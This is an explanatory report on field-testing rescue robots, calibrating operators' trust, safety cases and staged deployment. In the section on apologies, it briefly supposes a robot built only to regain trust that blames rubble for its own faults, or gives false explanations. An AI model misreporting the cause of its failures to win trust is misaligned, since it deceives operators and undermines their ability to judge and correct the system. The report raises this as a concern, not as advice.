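The worst run often matters more to rescuers than the average. In the Brisbane missions, the autonomous robots found 13 objects on average but only seven in their worst run. Averaging could also hide a rare catastrophe, so Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of rule violations out of their overall reliability score. But the worst score depends on the number of runs. A problem that affects one mission in 20 has only a 26% chance of appearing in six runs, so six runs without a bad score are weak evidence of dependability.

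Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire after the mission, such as NASA-TLX. They can add a direct measure, such as the delays in checking images during the Brisbane missions.

Researchers can study some aspects of teamwork without a robot. In a search-and-rescue task built in Minecraft for a DARPA programme, each team of three had a medic to treat victims, an engineer to clear obstacles and a transporter to move victims. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath (2025) analysed 222 transcripts of the teams' conversations in *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue*. Software sorted the transcripts into eight groups by topic, and team scores differed significantly between the groups. Teams in the lowest-scoring group had long periods of inaction and divided both the work and the talking unevenly.

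The researchers could predict a transcript's group with 47% accuracy from its first tenth and 76% from its first third. They propose that a software adviser could use such predictions to help a weak team early. But the second- and third-lowest-scoring groups consisted mostly of first attempts, so the predictions may partly reflect a lack of practice. The researchers also left out data from the AI advisers in the experiment, so their analysis can't show whether an adviser's help improves the score. Minecraft is useful for repeating a mission cheaply and recording everything people do, but it doesn't reproduce physical problems such as a robot slipping on wet concrete.

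### A minimum report for a field trial

Anyone deciding whether to trust the results of a field trial needs at least the following information:

- the versions of the hardware and software, with any changes made between runs
- the number of different courses, the runs on each, and whether the developers or operators had seen the courses before
- the ranges of terrain, light, weather and radio conditions, and any disturbances the testers added
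- the definitions of success and failure, which the team should fix before the first run
- the result of every run, including aborted ones, and the worst run in detail
- the number of people involved, including safety pilots, with their training and workload
- the number, length and reasons of all interventions
- the median recovery time and the number of robots that never recovered
- the bound on the failure rate, calculated by course as well as by run

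Grouping runs by course can change the conclusion. Suppose a robot completes 22 of 24 runs, with three runs on each of eight courses, and both failures happen on the same course. If the team treats all 24 runs as independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 24%. But if it counts courses instead, the robot had trouble on one of eight, and the 95% upper bound on the share of courses where it has trouble is 47%. The second figure is more relevant to a rescue service that is about to send the robot somewhere new.

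## How can people's trust be matched to what the robots can do?

An operator has to decide in each new room whether to let a robot work alone, even if it has done well on many courses. That decision depends partly on trust, which Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), tie to situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, uses their terms "misuse" for relying on a machine inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting its help when it would have been right. Overtrust tends to cause misuse, and undertrust disuse. Calibrated trust, which matches what the machine can do in the current situation, should reduce both.

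A single level of trust can't match a robot whose reliability changes from room to room. Suppose a robot completes its task in 95% of clear rooms and 45% of smoky ones, and half of the rooms are smoky. A failure delays the team by 10 minutes, while supervising the robot takes 2 minutes and prevents the failure.

| What the operator does | Average loss in a clear room | Average loss in a smoky room | Average over the building |
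|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the robot alone | 0.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Always supervises | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Supervises only in smoke | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.25 minutes |

An operator who knows only the 70% average will supervise everywhere. Their trust is right on average, but too low in clear rooms and too high in smoky ones. Knowing the rate for each kind of room would save another 45 seconds per room, provided the operator can tell which kind the robot is in. Smoke is easier to recognize than a hazard such as the *ForEnt* bog, which an operator can't easily identify.

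### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A common one, the Trust Perception Scale, asks what percentage of the time a robot is, for example, dependable or unresponsive. The Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale also asks whether the team's communication, the task and the physical environment are reliable, so a low score may reflect doubts about the environment as much as doubts about the robot. Webb and Hunt point out that people interpret the words in such questionnaires differently. They also think that survey questions would be unwelcome during a dangerous mission.

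Observing people's behaviour can provide evidence of their trust without interrupting them. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, estimate trust from the commands that people and robots exchange. Their software first learns from earlier interactions how trust and other factors affect the rate of each type of message. It then updates its estimate of trust with Bayes' rule as new messages arrive.

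Suppose an operator who trusts a robot overrides it once every 10 minutes on average, and one who distrusts it does so every 2 minutes. If the two are equally likely at first and overrides come at random, two overrides in 5 minutes raise the probability of distrust to 77%. But if smoke makes even a trusting operator override the robot every 2 minutes, the same two overrides provide no evidence about trust.

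How much people rely on a robot can differ from the trust they report in questionnaires, because reliance doesn't depend only on trust. An operator may leave a robot alone because they are too busy to intervene, or use a robot they distrust because nothing else fits through a gap. Performance can also improve without a significant change in reported trust, as it did in the CSIRO trial of help requests.

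Even a direct measure of reliance can mislead. In Wolff's experiment, 66 volunteers directed a robot through a damaged building in the online game Roblox and chose medical help for the victims. An experimenter secretly played the robot, which recommended the right help 70% of the time. Wolff defined reliance as the share of recommendations that people accepted, and treated 0.70 as the calibrated value. The averages were between 0.697 and 0.724, which looks almost perfect. But people could respond to 100 such recommendations in very different ways:

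| How the person decides | Accepted | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Accepts 70 at random | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| Accepts only the right ones | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The last two people have the same reliance score, but only the last relies on the robot appropriately. The person who accepts 70 at random would choose the right help for at most 58 victims, fewer than someone who accepted everything. Researchers therefore need to report reliance separately for right and wrong recommendations.

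### Overtrust in a staged fire

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from a Georgia Tech experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Each participant first followed a robot in an ordinary building. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led participants to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

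The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the marked doorway they had used to enter. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

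The formula for trials without a failure gives 95% confidence that at least 89% of similar people would follow the robot in this situation, and 95% confidence that at least 79% of those who had seen its errors would. The sample is therefore large enough to show that following the robot was common, at least among college students, who made up most of the volunteers.

In smaller follow-up studies with another 16 people, some still followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some headed towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

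The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations the researchers offered other than overtrust. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that they had to follow it to complete the experiment. They also had a good reason to follow it, because the familiar way out was full of smoke and the robot was pointing somewhere else. A person with little trust in the robot might have made the same choice. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the robot's directions there were plainly bad, but few people faced that choice and some refused.

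Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that people in emergencies often react to a robot without considering how well it performs. Wagner helped run the Georgia Tech experiment, and in 2021 he knew of only one test outside his own group's research that used a physical evacuation robot with people. That robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The two tests differed in many ways, so this doesn't refute the Georgia Tech result, but it suggests that whether people follow a robot depends heavily on the situation.

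People also seem less forgiving of robots' mistakes in simulations. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) uses virtual mazes to study how a robot's performance, the danger and people's motivation affect whether they follow the robot. Georgia Tech reports that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Either real smoke and time pressure make people more willing to follow a robot, or people find it easier to look for another route when the mistake is on a screen.

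*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) also reports overtrust, but in a computer model where five simulated people work with five robots and adjust their trust by fixed rules. The table shows averages over 50 runs of three scenarios, with trust scored from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Successful tasks |
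|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| Unreliable robots | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |
| Reliable robots, initial distrust | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |

Kalluri describes the middle row as dangerous overtrust, and trust there is far above performance. But the final trust levels are in the same order as the starting levels, which Kalluri chose. The rise from 70 to 73.2 is also strange, because two thirds of the tasks failed and, in the model, a failure reduces trust by more than a success increases it. Something else in the model must have offset the failures, perhaps the robots' messages or people not seeing every outcome.

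Only four of the model's eight influences on trust matched the range found in an earlier analysis of human experiments. That analysis found a correlation of 0.60 between robot performance and trust, so performance did matter considerably to people in those experiments. The simulation shows how overtrust could persist, but it isn't evidence that overtrust does persist.

### Undertrust after visible failures

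People's trust often falls when they see a robot fail. In a virtual search-and-rescue experiment from 2024, 23 teams worked with a robot navigator that was either reliable or unreliable. The unreliable robot lowered people's trust in the robot, but not in one another. This is what calibrated trust should look like, since only the robot deserved less trust.

A fall in trust becomes undertrust only if it goes further than the evidence justifies. Suppose a robot fails 5% of the time in ordinary rooms, but one room in ten has a hidden hazard that raises its failure rate to 60%. Before the robot enters a room, the operator should expect an 89.5% chance of success. If it fails, the probability that the room is hazardous rises from 10% to 57%, and a second attempt there has only a 64% chance of success. In the next room, the chance is still 89.5%, assuming that the failure didn't damage the robot.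 The operator is therefore right to lose trust quickly in the first room, but would undertrust the robot by carrying all of that distrust into the next.

People may judge a robot's reliability before they have enough evidence, as participants did in a virtual-reality experiment described in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024). Judging too early can lead people to trust a robot too much or too little. For example, a robot with a 70% success rate has a 17% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so an operator who trusts it completely after five successes may have seen a lucky run.

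In an experiment that Webb and Hunt describe, 22 people each searched a large room with two robots they could call for help. Partway through, the researchers cut communication, so the robots stopped responding. One participant blamed the robot for not coming to help and said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." An operator in a collapsed building could also mistake a lost signal for a faulty robot, and stop using one that works well within radio range.

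In another simulated search, built from recorded videos of the game Minecraft, the robot stopped twice in the first mission and six times in the second. Trust in the robot fell significantly between the missions, although fire or gas caused some of the stops. But people answered a questionnaire about how often the robot malfunctioned or failed to respond, so the lower scores may partly be accurate reports of what they saw.

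### Showing confidence

Displaying the robot's confidence in each recommendation can help people decide when to trust it. Suppose a robot is right 70% of the time overall, but 90% of the time on the half of its recommendations it labels confident and 50% of the time on the half it labels doubtful. A person who checks only the 50 doubtful recommendations out of 100 will catch 25 of the 30 errors. If the labels were random, checking 50 would catch only 15 on average.

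Wolff tested a confidence display in the Roblox search but randomized the confidence shown for each victim. The average of 70% matched the robot's overall accuracy, but people couldn't use the display to identify which recommendations were wrong. Average trust on a seven-point scale was slightly higher with the display (5.34 versus 5.20 in one mission and 5.14 versus 5.09 in the other). The thesis's abstract presents this difference as a finding, but it wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the change in reliance. The sample was smaller than the study needed, and Wolff suspects that many participants clicked through the surveys without reading every question.

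The experiment tested whether seeing a confidence number makes people trust a robot more, not whether it helps them spot the robot's errors, so it doesn't show that confidence displays are useless. A fair test would need confidence that is higher when the robot is right. Rabanser and colleagues' tests of language models suggest that this may be hard to achieve.

### Explaining decisions

An explanation can give the operator something to check. "The stairs are blocked" is more useful than a confidence of 40%, because the operator may be able to see the stairs. The Minecraft experiment compared groups given explanations on request, a live map with status indicators, both, or neither. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the groups, but those with explanations, the map or both were better at identifying victims, hazards and why the robot had stopped.

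Explanations can also persuade people to follow a robot that is wrong. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an emergency in which a robot directed people one way while the crowd moved another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. This would help if the crowd were going the wrong way, but a robot with an outdated map could give the same explanation while directing people to a blocked exit.

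Wolff cites earlier work in which people who saw only a robot's confidence felt they understood how it made decisions, although they had been told nothing about that. People's sense that they understand a robot is therefore a poor sign that they do. Researchers should test explanations with robots that are sometimes wrong and count how often people reject the bad advice.

Better explanations also don't necessarily change how people respond to results. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) found that the outcome had a consistent effect on trust across the levels of transparency compared. An operator who understands why a robot failed may still trust it less.

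### Stating limits and practising failures

Wolff also told participants in advance that the robot was right about 70% of the time. This may explain why their average reliance was so close to 0.70 with or without the confidence display. But everyone was told this, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it mattered. The overall figure couldn't help them judge which recommendations to doubt. A rescue team would benefit more from separate figures, such as "95% in clear rooms, 45% in smoke", if tests had established those rates.

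Webb and Hunt recommend training people before a mission on what a robot can do and where it may fail. This training includes correcting misleading images of the robot. For example, an operator who thinks of it as a loyal search dog may expect it to notice that someone is in danger. However, the Georgia Tech experiment suggests that a warning alone isn't always enough, since people followed a robot after hearing that it was broken. The robot's sign still identified it as an emergency guide, which may have weakened the warning.

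Practice could make a warning more convincing, but the kind of practice probably matters. Seeing the robot get lost on the way to a meeting room did not stop anyone from following it later in the staged fire, whereas errors during the emergency did stop some people. This suggests that operators should experience failures in the task they will perform, under similar time pressure. The evidence is indirect because nobody in that experiment received training and then faced a second emergency.

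Rare failures may not appear during a short period of practice or testing. Trainers may therefore need to stage some, but they should also tell operators the real failure rate, because staged failures could otherwise make operators trust the robots too little. Seeing successful runs can also help prevent undertrust. Operators who let robots work and only watched sometimes came to trust them more, as in the Brisbane missions.

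### Apologizing or explaining afterwards

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied how trust recovers after a robot refuses to help. In a 20-minute computer game, 38 people fought fires with a simulated robot, whose help they needed to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot declined a request because it was helping someone else to evacuate. Half of the players saw only "I'm busy", while the others also learned the reason. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases. The players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game and completed a longer questionnaire before and after it.

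| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Rating just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| Rating at the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |
| Questionnaire before the game | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| Questionnaire after the game | 64.2 | 66.4 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, so the explanation did not prevent the initial drop. By the end, players who received the explanation had regained 98% of the lost points, compared with 51% in the other group. The difference between the final ratings was statistically significant. This is good evidence that a short explanation can help trust recover faster, at least in a game.

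The questionnaire results are less clear. Scores fell by 6.4 points in the group without an explanation and 5.8 points in the group with one. Webb and colleagues emphasize that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The explanation may have restored people's willingness to work with this robot without changing their broader opinion of it, or one of the two measures may be misleading.

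The explanation was also longer and more polite than "I'm busy", so the tone could account for some of the effect. More importantly, the robot had a good reason for refusing, and the experiment did not test whether a false explanation would have worked equally well. If it would have, explanations can restore trust without calibrating it.

Other research that Webb and colleagues review adds to this worry. In one navigation experiment, blaming outside factors restored trust better than any other explanation. A robot designed only to regain trust could therefore blame the rubble for its own faults. Apologies have helped when people thought the robot's error came from a lack of competence, but no strategy fully restored trust after repeated violations. It seems reasonable for people to stop accepting apologies from a robot that keeps failing.

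### Restoring trust or keeping it sufficient

Supporters of trust repair worry that a team will stop using a good robot after one bad experience. Several experiments have found that trust falls faster after a mistake than it rises after a success, and a rescue team may not have time to wait for it to recover. Li and Zhang give the example of a robot that detects a gas leak while a person wants it to keep rescuing victims. A robot that obeyed more whenever trust fell might leave the leak alone and endanger everyone. Li and Zhang therefore want robots to actively establish, maintain and repair trust, so that people will accept their decisions when the robots have better information.

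Webb and Hunt include trust repair in their proposal but think it is too narrow a goal. They argue for "satisficing", or keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. The amount of trust needed can change even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, letting a slow robot map an empty building requires less trust than letting a drone fly near civilians. If trust is too low for the next task, the team can raise it or give a person more control so that less trust is needed. If trust is too high, the robot or a teammate can lower it by warning about the robot's limits.

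This matters most when trust has to form quickly. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) notes that people in newly formed teams must develop trust immediately, with little experience of one another. Restoring an earlier level of trust makes little sense if that level was mostly a guess. Webb and Hunt also think that some morally difficult decisions require more trust than a robot can or should earn, so a person has to make them.

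The two approaches can lead to different actions after the same failure. Suppose an operator wants at least an 80% chance of success before letting a robot climb a staircase alone. The operator put the chance at 85% until the robot slipped, and then at 50%. If the robot actually succeeds 95% of the time, both approaches rightly involve raising trust. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, raising trust to 85%, or even to 80%, would create overtrust. It would be better to have a person steer the robot, which is an option under satisficing but not under a strategy aimed only at repairing trust.

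Satisficing is therefore the better general goal, but the level of trust considered "sufficient" needs an upper limit based on the robot's actual reliability on that task. Satisficing also depends on measuring trust during the mission, and Webb and Hunt acknowledge that evidence for the available measures is still weak. If the software misclassifies a justified intervention as a lack of trust, it might reassure an operator who is right to be worried. Handing control to a person also has drawbacks, particularly when the operator is busy or the radio link is poor. In those conditions, repairing justified trust in a reliable robot could save more time than handing over control.

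An experiment could test the two views against each other by varying what happens after the first failure. The fault would disappear in half of the missions and persist in the other half. Some teams would work with a robot that tries to restore trust, and others with one that seeks only enough trust for the next task and otherwise hands over control. A third group would receive only an accurate status report. Researchers would record how often people relied on working and faulty robots, how many victims they found and how long the handovers took.

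Repair would be the better approach if it led people to rely again on working robots but not on faulty ones, and if those teams found more victims. Satisficing would be better if its teams found at least as many victims while relying less on faulty robots. If the accurate status report worked as well as either, robots might not need to manage people's trust at all.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. Suppose 70% of people rely on a faulty robot under one approach and 50% under the other. If each person made one decision, researchers would need about 93 people per group, compared with Webb and colleagues' 19, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

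## When is a team dependable enough to deploy?

A rescue service usually has to decide whether to send in its robots long before anyone has run experiments of that size. A success rate alone isn't enough to make that decision, because the same robot can save lives in one role and cause deaths in another. The decision also depends on what would happen without the robot.

### One robot in different roles

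Suppose an earthquake has trapped ten people, each in a different building, on a street of 20 buildings. A rescue crew takes an hour to search a building and misses 5% of the people. A robot can scan the whole street quickly but misses 20%. If the robot replaces the crew's search, the expected number of people missed rises from 0.5 to 2. If the crew still searches every building and the robot only sets the order, the number stays at 0.5.

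When the robot only sets the search order, its errors cause delays. Suppose it flags eight of the ten occupied buildings and one of the ten empty ones, and the crew searches those nine first. Measured to the end of each building's search, the eight people in flagged buildings wait 5 hours on average and the other two wait 15. In a random order, everyone would wait 10.5 hours on average. The robot's list cuts the overall average to 7 hours, but the two people it missed wait 4.5 hours longer.

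The comparison changes if the crew has only ten hours, perhaps because nobody is likely to survive longer than that.

| What the robot does | People missed if the crew has time for all 20 buildings | People missed if the crew has time for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Sets the order of the crew's search | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Chooses which buildings the crew searches at all | 2.4 | 2.4 |
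| Replaces the crew's search | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Replacing the crew with the robot is a bad idea when there is plenty of time, but with only ten hours it is about as good as having the robot set the search order, because half of the buildings would otherwise go unsearched. Letting the robot choose which buildings the crew searches misses more people than replacing the crew, though it may sound more cautious, because both the robot and the crew have to detect each person.

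The robot's role can also change during a mission without anyone deciding to change it. If the crew runs out of time or starts to trust the robot too much, a list meant to set the search order also determines who is never searched for. Before using such a list, a rescue service should ask what would happen if the crew got only halfway through it.

### Danger, delay and mistakes that last

The example ignores the danger to rescuers. If every missed person dies and all lives count equally, replacing a crew that has time to search all 20 buildings leads to 1.5 more deaths. The replacement would be worthwhile only if searching killed more than one rescuer for every 13 buildings. If only one building in 50 held a person, the break-even point would be one rescuer for every 333 buildings. A robot is therefore most useful as a replacement in dangerous buildings that are probably empty. At the German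 chemical plant, nobody could safely stand beside the valve, so the operators did not have to show that their robot was as good as a person.

The robot can also delay the search if the crew has to wait for it to scan the street. The list saves an average of 3.5 hours, so in that case it is useful only if the scan takes less time.

A robot that gets stuck may need rescuing. If this happens in one building in 20, a team searching a street of 20 buildings should expect it once. Sending someone in to fetch the robot would take time from the search and expose that person to the danger the robot was supposed to spare them. The team should therefore decide before the mission when it will abandon a robot, because the temptation to save an expensive machine will be stronger once it is stuck.

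Some errors are also much easier to correct than others. If a robot misses a person, a crew that searches every building will eventually reach them, but that may be too late if excavators have already started work because the robot wrongly reported the building empty. In Gulf News' *AI-powered drones revolutionize emergency response in Abu Dhabi*, an official says the goal is for a drone to be the first responder to emergencies. The drone would mainly give crews information, such as the path of a fire, where floodwater is collecting and which evacuation routes are safe. Crews can often check a report about floodwater before acting on it, but people who follow a wrong evacuation route into a fire may be unable to get back out.

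### Early use or proof first?

One argument for using robots early in emergencies is that the alternative may be no search at all. No person could have entered the gap that the snake robot searched in La Guaira. Even a robot that missed 80% of people in such gaps would find two in ten who would otherwise have had no chance. Proving a high success rate first could also take a very long time, since it requires hundreds of trials.

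The first argument for waiting is that there may be an alternative to the robots. Dogs, listening devices or a crew with timber props might search the same place a few hours later. A robot team also takes up radio channels, space and the attention of the people in charge. It is hard to learn how well the robots work from an emergency, because often nobody finds out whom they missed. The people who bear the risk are also trapped and can't agree to it.

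False reassurance is probably the most serious danger. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a gap holds a person. If a robot that misses 80% of people searches it and finds nobody, the chance is still

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) = 8.2%

assuming that the robot never mistakes an empty gap for an occupied one. The search has told the team almost nothing, so abandoning the gap because of it would be a mistake. With a robot that misses 20%, the chance falls to 2.2%, which might justify moving on to another building first.

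Deploying a robot before it has been shown to be dependable seems reasonable when it searches a place that nobody else can, as long as the team doesn't treat a negative result as proof that the place is empty. The team also has to account for the time the robot could take from another search. If the robot would replace a search that people could do well, it should be shown to be dependable first.

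The decision is hardest in intermediate cases, such as when a mediocre robot could search now but a good crew could arrive in six hours. The team can often send the robot now and the crew later. If it can't do both, it has to estimate how quickly the victims' chances of survival fall. A general rule for or against early use won't help much.

### Safety cases for changing surroundings

Whichever role a rescue service chooses for a robot, it has to explain why the robot is good enough for that role. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), describes how to write one for an autonomous system. It divides the main claim into two parts. The developers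 have to show that the system is safe enough within its operating conditions, and that it remains safe enough if it leaves them.

For the robot that sets the order of a search, a very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Following the robot's list causes no more deaths than the crew's usual order |
| Operating conditions | Concrete buildings of up to three storeys, slopes of up to 30 degrees, at least 5 metres of visibility and a working radio link |
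| Evidence | Results from exercises in such buildings, including every person the robot missed |
| Outside the conditions | The robot reports the problem and retreats if it can, and the crew treats the building as unsearched |

The evidence has to cover specific hazards. SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision it makes. For example, a robot crossing a room may decide to keep going where water has weakened the floor. The same decision would be harmless on a sound floor, so a list of component failures would not include this hazard.

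Developers also have to choose how precisely to describe the operating conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose specification mentions walls but not what they are made of, even though some sensors can't detect translucent walls. A rescue robot's specification could have the same problem if it mentions "rubble" without saying what the rubble is made of. But each extra detail multiplies the number of combinations to test. SACE acknowledges that nobody can list every scenario in a complex, open environment such as a city street, and listing them for a collapsed building is at least as hard.

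### Leaving the stated conditions

A robot can respond to leaving its operating conditions only if it detects that it has left them. If it can't measure a condition directly, it may need to measure a substitute. In one of SACE's examples, a car that can drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain uses its automatic wiper sensor to judge when the rain is too heavy. SACE also describes a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit, to allow for errors and delays. Near a limit, a system can switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", so it may be better for it to assume that it is outside for a minimum time.

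Visibility and radio signal strength are fairly easy to monitor this way. A ceiling's strength is much harder to monitor, since a weak ceiling may show no clear sign before it collapses. A safety case shouldn't depend on a condition that the robot can't check, unless a person can check it before the robot goes in.

SACE requires a minimum risk strategy, a plan for keeping danger as low as possible when the system is outside its operating conditions. This can be a fallback such as retreating, or a set of behaviours like a satellite's safe mode, in which the satellite turns its solar panels to the sun and listens for commands. It can also mean handing control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. That figure may not apply to rescue robots, but a robot moving at half a metre per second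 would travel more than 17 metres in that time. Operators who rarely take over also get little practice, and they have to take over in the most difficult situations.

Giving control back to the robot can be dangerous too. An operator might steer a robot into a room outside its operating conditions and then let go of the joystick. In SACE's model, a robot should never start working autonomously in such a place, so the software needs to check the conditions before resuming autonomous operation, even if the robot was working well by itself a minute earlier.

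SACE covers work done before deployment on individual systems. It doesn't fully cover several robots working together, so a rescue team would need a further argument about common-cause failures and shared maps. Somebody must also have defined "safe enough" before SACE can be applied. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. In a rescue, the trapped people can't take part in the decision, so the rescue service should at least explain publicly how it decided.

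UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, also requires a safety case, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or set a pass mark for performance. It adds safety performance indicators, measurements that developers keep checking after deployment to see whether the safety case's claims still hold. For the search robot, one indicator could be the number of people crews find in buildings the robot did not flag.

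### Can a safety case be trusted?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who prepare them usually want approval, so they look for evidence that the system is safe and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

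Defenders of safety cases reply that weak assumptions can be even harder to spot with other methods. A safety case has to explain why passing 20 tests is relevant to a burning warehouse, which gives critics a specific argument to attack, unlike a certificate that only records that the robot passed. SACE also requires developers to justify their confidence in important steps, such as listing the hazards, and recommends that a range of experienced people review the scenarios and compare them with data from real use.

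This reply is convincing only if the reviewers are independent and can reject the argument. Even then, they can't check a hazard that nobody has thought of. Disasters pose a further problem, because narrow operating conditions will exclude much of a collapsed building, while broad ones will leave most of what the developers claim without evidence. A narrow claim is preferable because the crew can then tell when to stop relying on the robot.

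### Starting with limited roles

A rescue service can collect the missing evidence by deploying a robot in stages, starting with a role where its errors do little harm and giving it a more important one only if it does well. The robot could first scan buildings without the crew seeing the results, so that its errors can't affect the search. It could then set the order of a complete search, and later search places that people can't enter. It would replace people last, starting with dangerous buildings that are probably empty.

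A complete search by the crew also tests the robot, since it reveals most of the people the robot missed. If the robot misses 20% of people, as its developers claim, there is only a 3% chance that at least five of the ten people in the example will be in unflagged buildings. Finding five there would be good reason to suspect that the robot misses more than 20%. This check disappears once the robot replaces the crew, so the service should keep searching a random sample of unflagged buildings.

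Before it starts, the service should write down which results would let the robot move to the next stage and which would make the service withdraw it. Grounds for withdrawal could include one false report that ends a search, or three missions in which the robot leaves its operating conditions without detecting that it has done so. Deciding this beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result once everyone has spent money and effort on the robot.

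Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, can provide a warning before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a robot injures someone once in 500 missions but comes close once in 20. In its first 40 missions, the team should expect two near misses but has a 92% chance of seeing no injury. The record of each near miss should include the conditions, the software version and what the operator did to prevent harm. Reports may rise because people have become more careful about reporting, so the service should look at what happened before it blames the robot.

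A software update that improves a robot's performance on stairs could worsen its performance in smoke, perhaps because it uses the same camera software for both. After each update, engineers should repeat a fixed set of tests, including every situation in which an earlier version failed, and add some test courses that the developers haven't seen. After a major change, the robot should also return to an earlier stage.

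### Field assessments in 2026

Two American assessments in 2026 included parts of this process. In one, described in Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took first responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a four-legged robot and radio networks that connect devices directly to one another. The robot, the RADēCO Cerberus, is based on Boston Dynamics' Spot and has cameras and an arm. (It is unrelated to the CERBERUS team in the Subterranean Challenge.) A responder steers it into a dangerous area and looks around from a distance.

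This is a sensible first role, because a person stays in control and the alternative may be to send a bomb technician. It also makes sense to test the robot and the radio together, since the robot is of little use in a building where the operator's signal can't reach it. But the DHS announcement is evidence only that the department has begun testing. It gives no results to show whether the robot is ready, and no conditions for moving it to a more autonomous role.

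After the vehicle tests in Hawaii, the US Army planned to award up to six prototype agreements worth as much as $2 million each, MeriTalk reports. In the second assessment, it will use the improved vehicles in missions designed with the unit that would receive them. It may then buy from one to three companies.

Soldiers have the most influence over which companies advance. They can judge well whether a vehicle is too loud or too difficult to use, but a few days of testing can't show them how often it will fail. The Army should consider their opinions alongside failure records.

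The vehicles are supposed to carry both supplies and casualties. An Army official said that moving one wounded soldier can take four others, so even a slow vehicle might be better than having soldiers carry the casualty. But a casualty may die if the vehicle tips over, while a crate of water is easy to replace. A unit could start by carrying supplies on the same routes, and carry casualties only after the vehicle has kept its falls and breakdowns within a stated limit.

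### Emergency triage and dispatch in the European Union

Some jurisdictions also set legal conditions, although several of the most relevant rules did not yet apply in early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and those used for triage in emergency healthcare. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records, provide for human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate and robust.

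These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include triage and dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including bans on certain practices and a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, can also cover a triage system.

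The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Since many rescue services are public authorities, a dispatch system bought by one in 2027 could operate for almost three years before it has to meet the new requirements. The exemption could also discourage developers from making a major safety improvement if it would make the requirements apply sooner.

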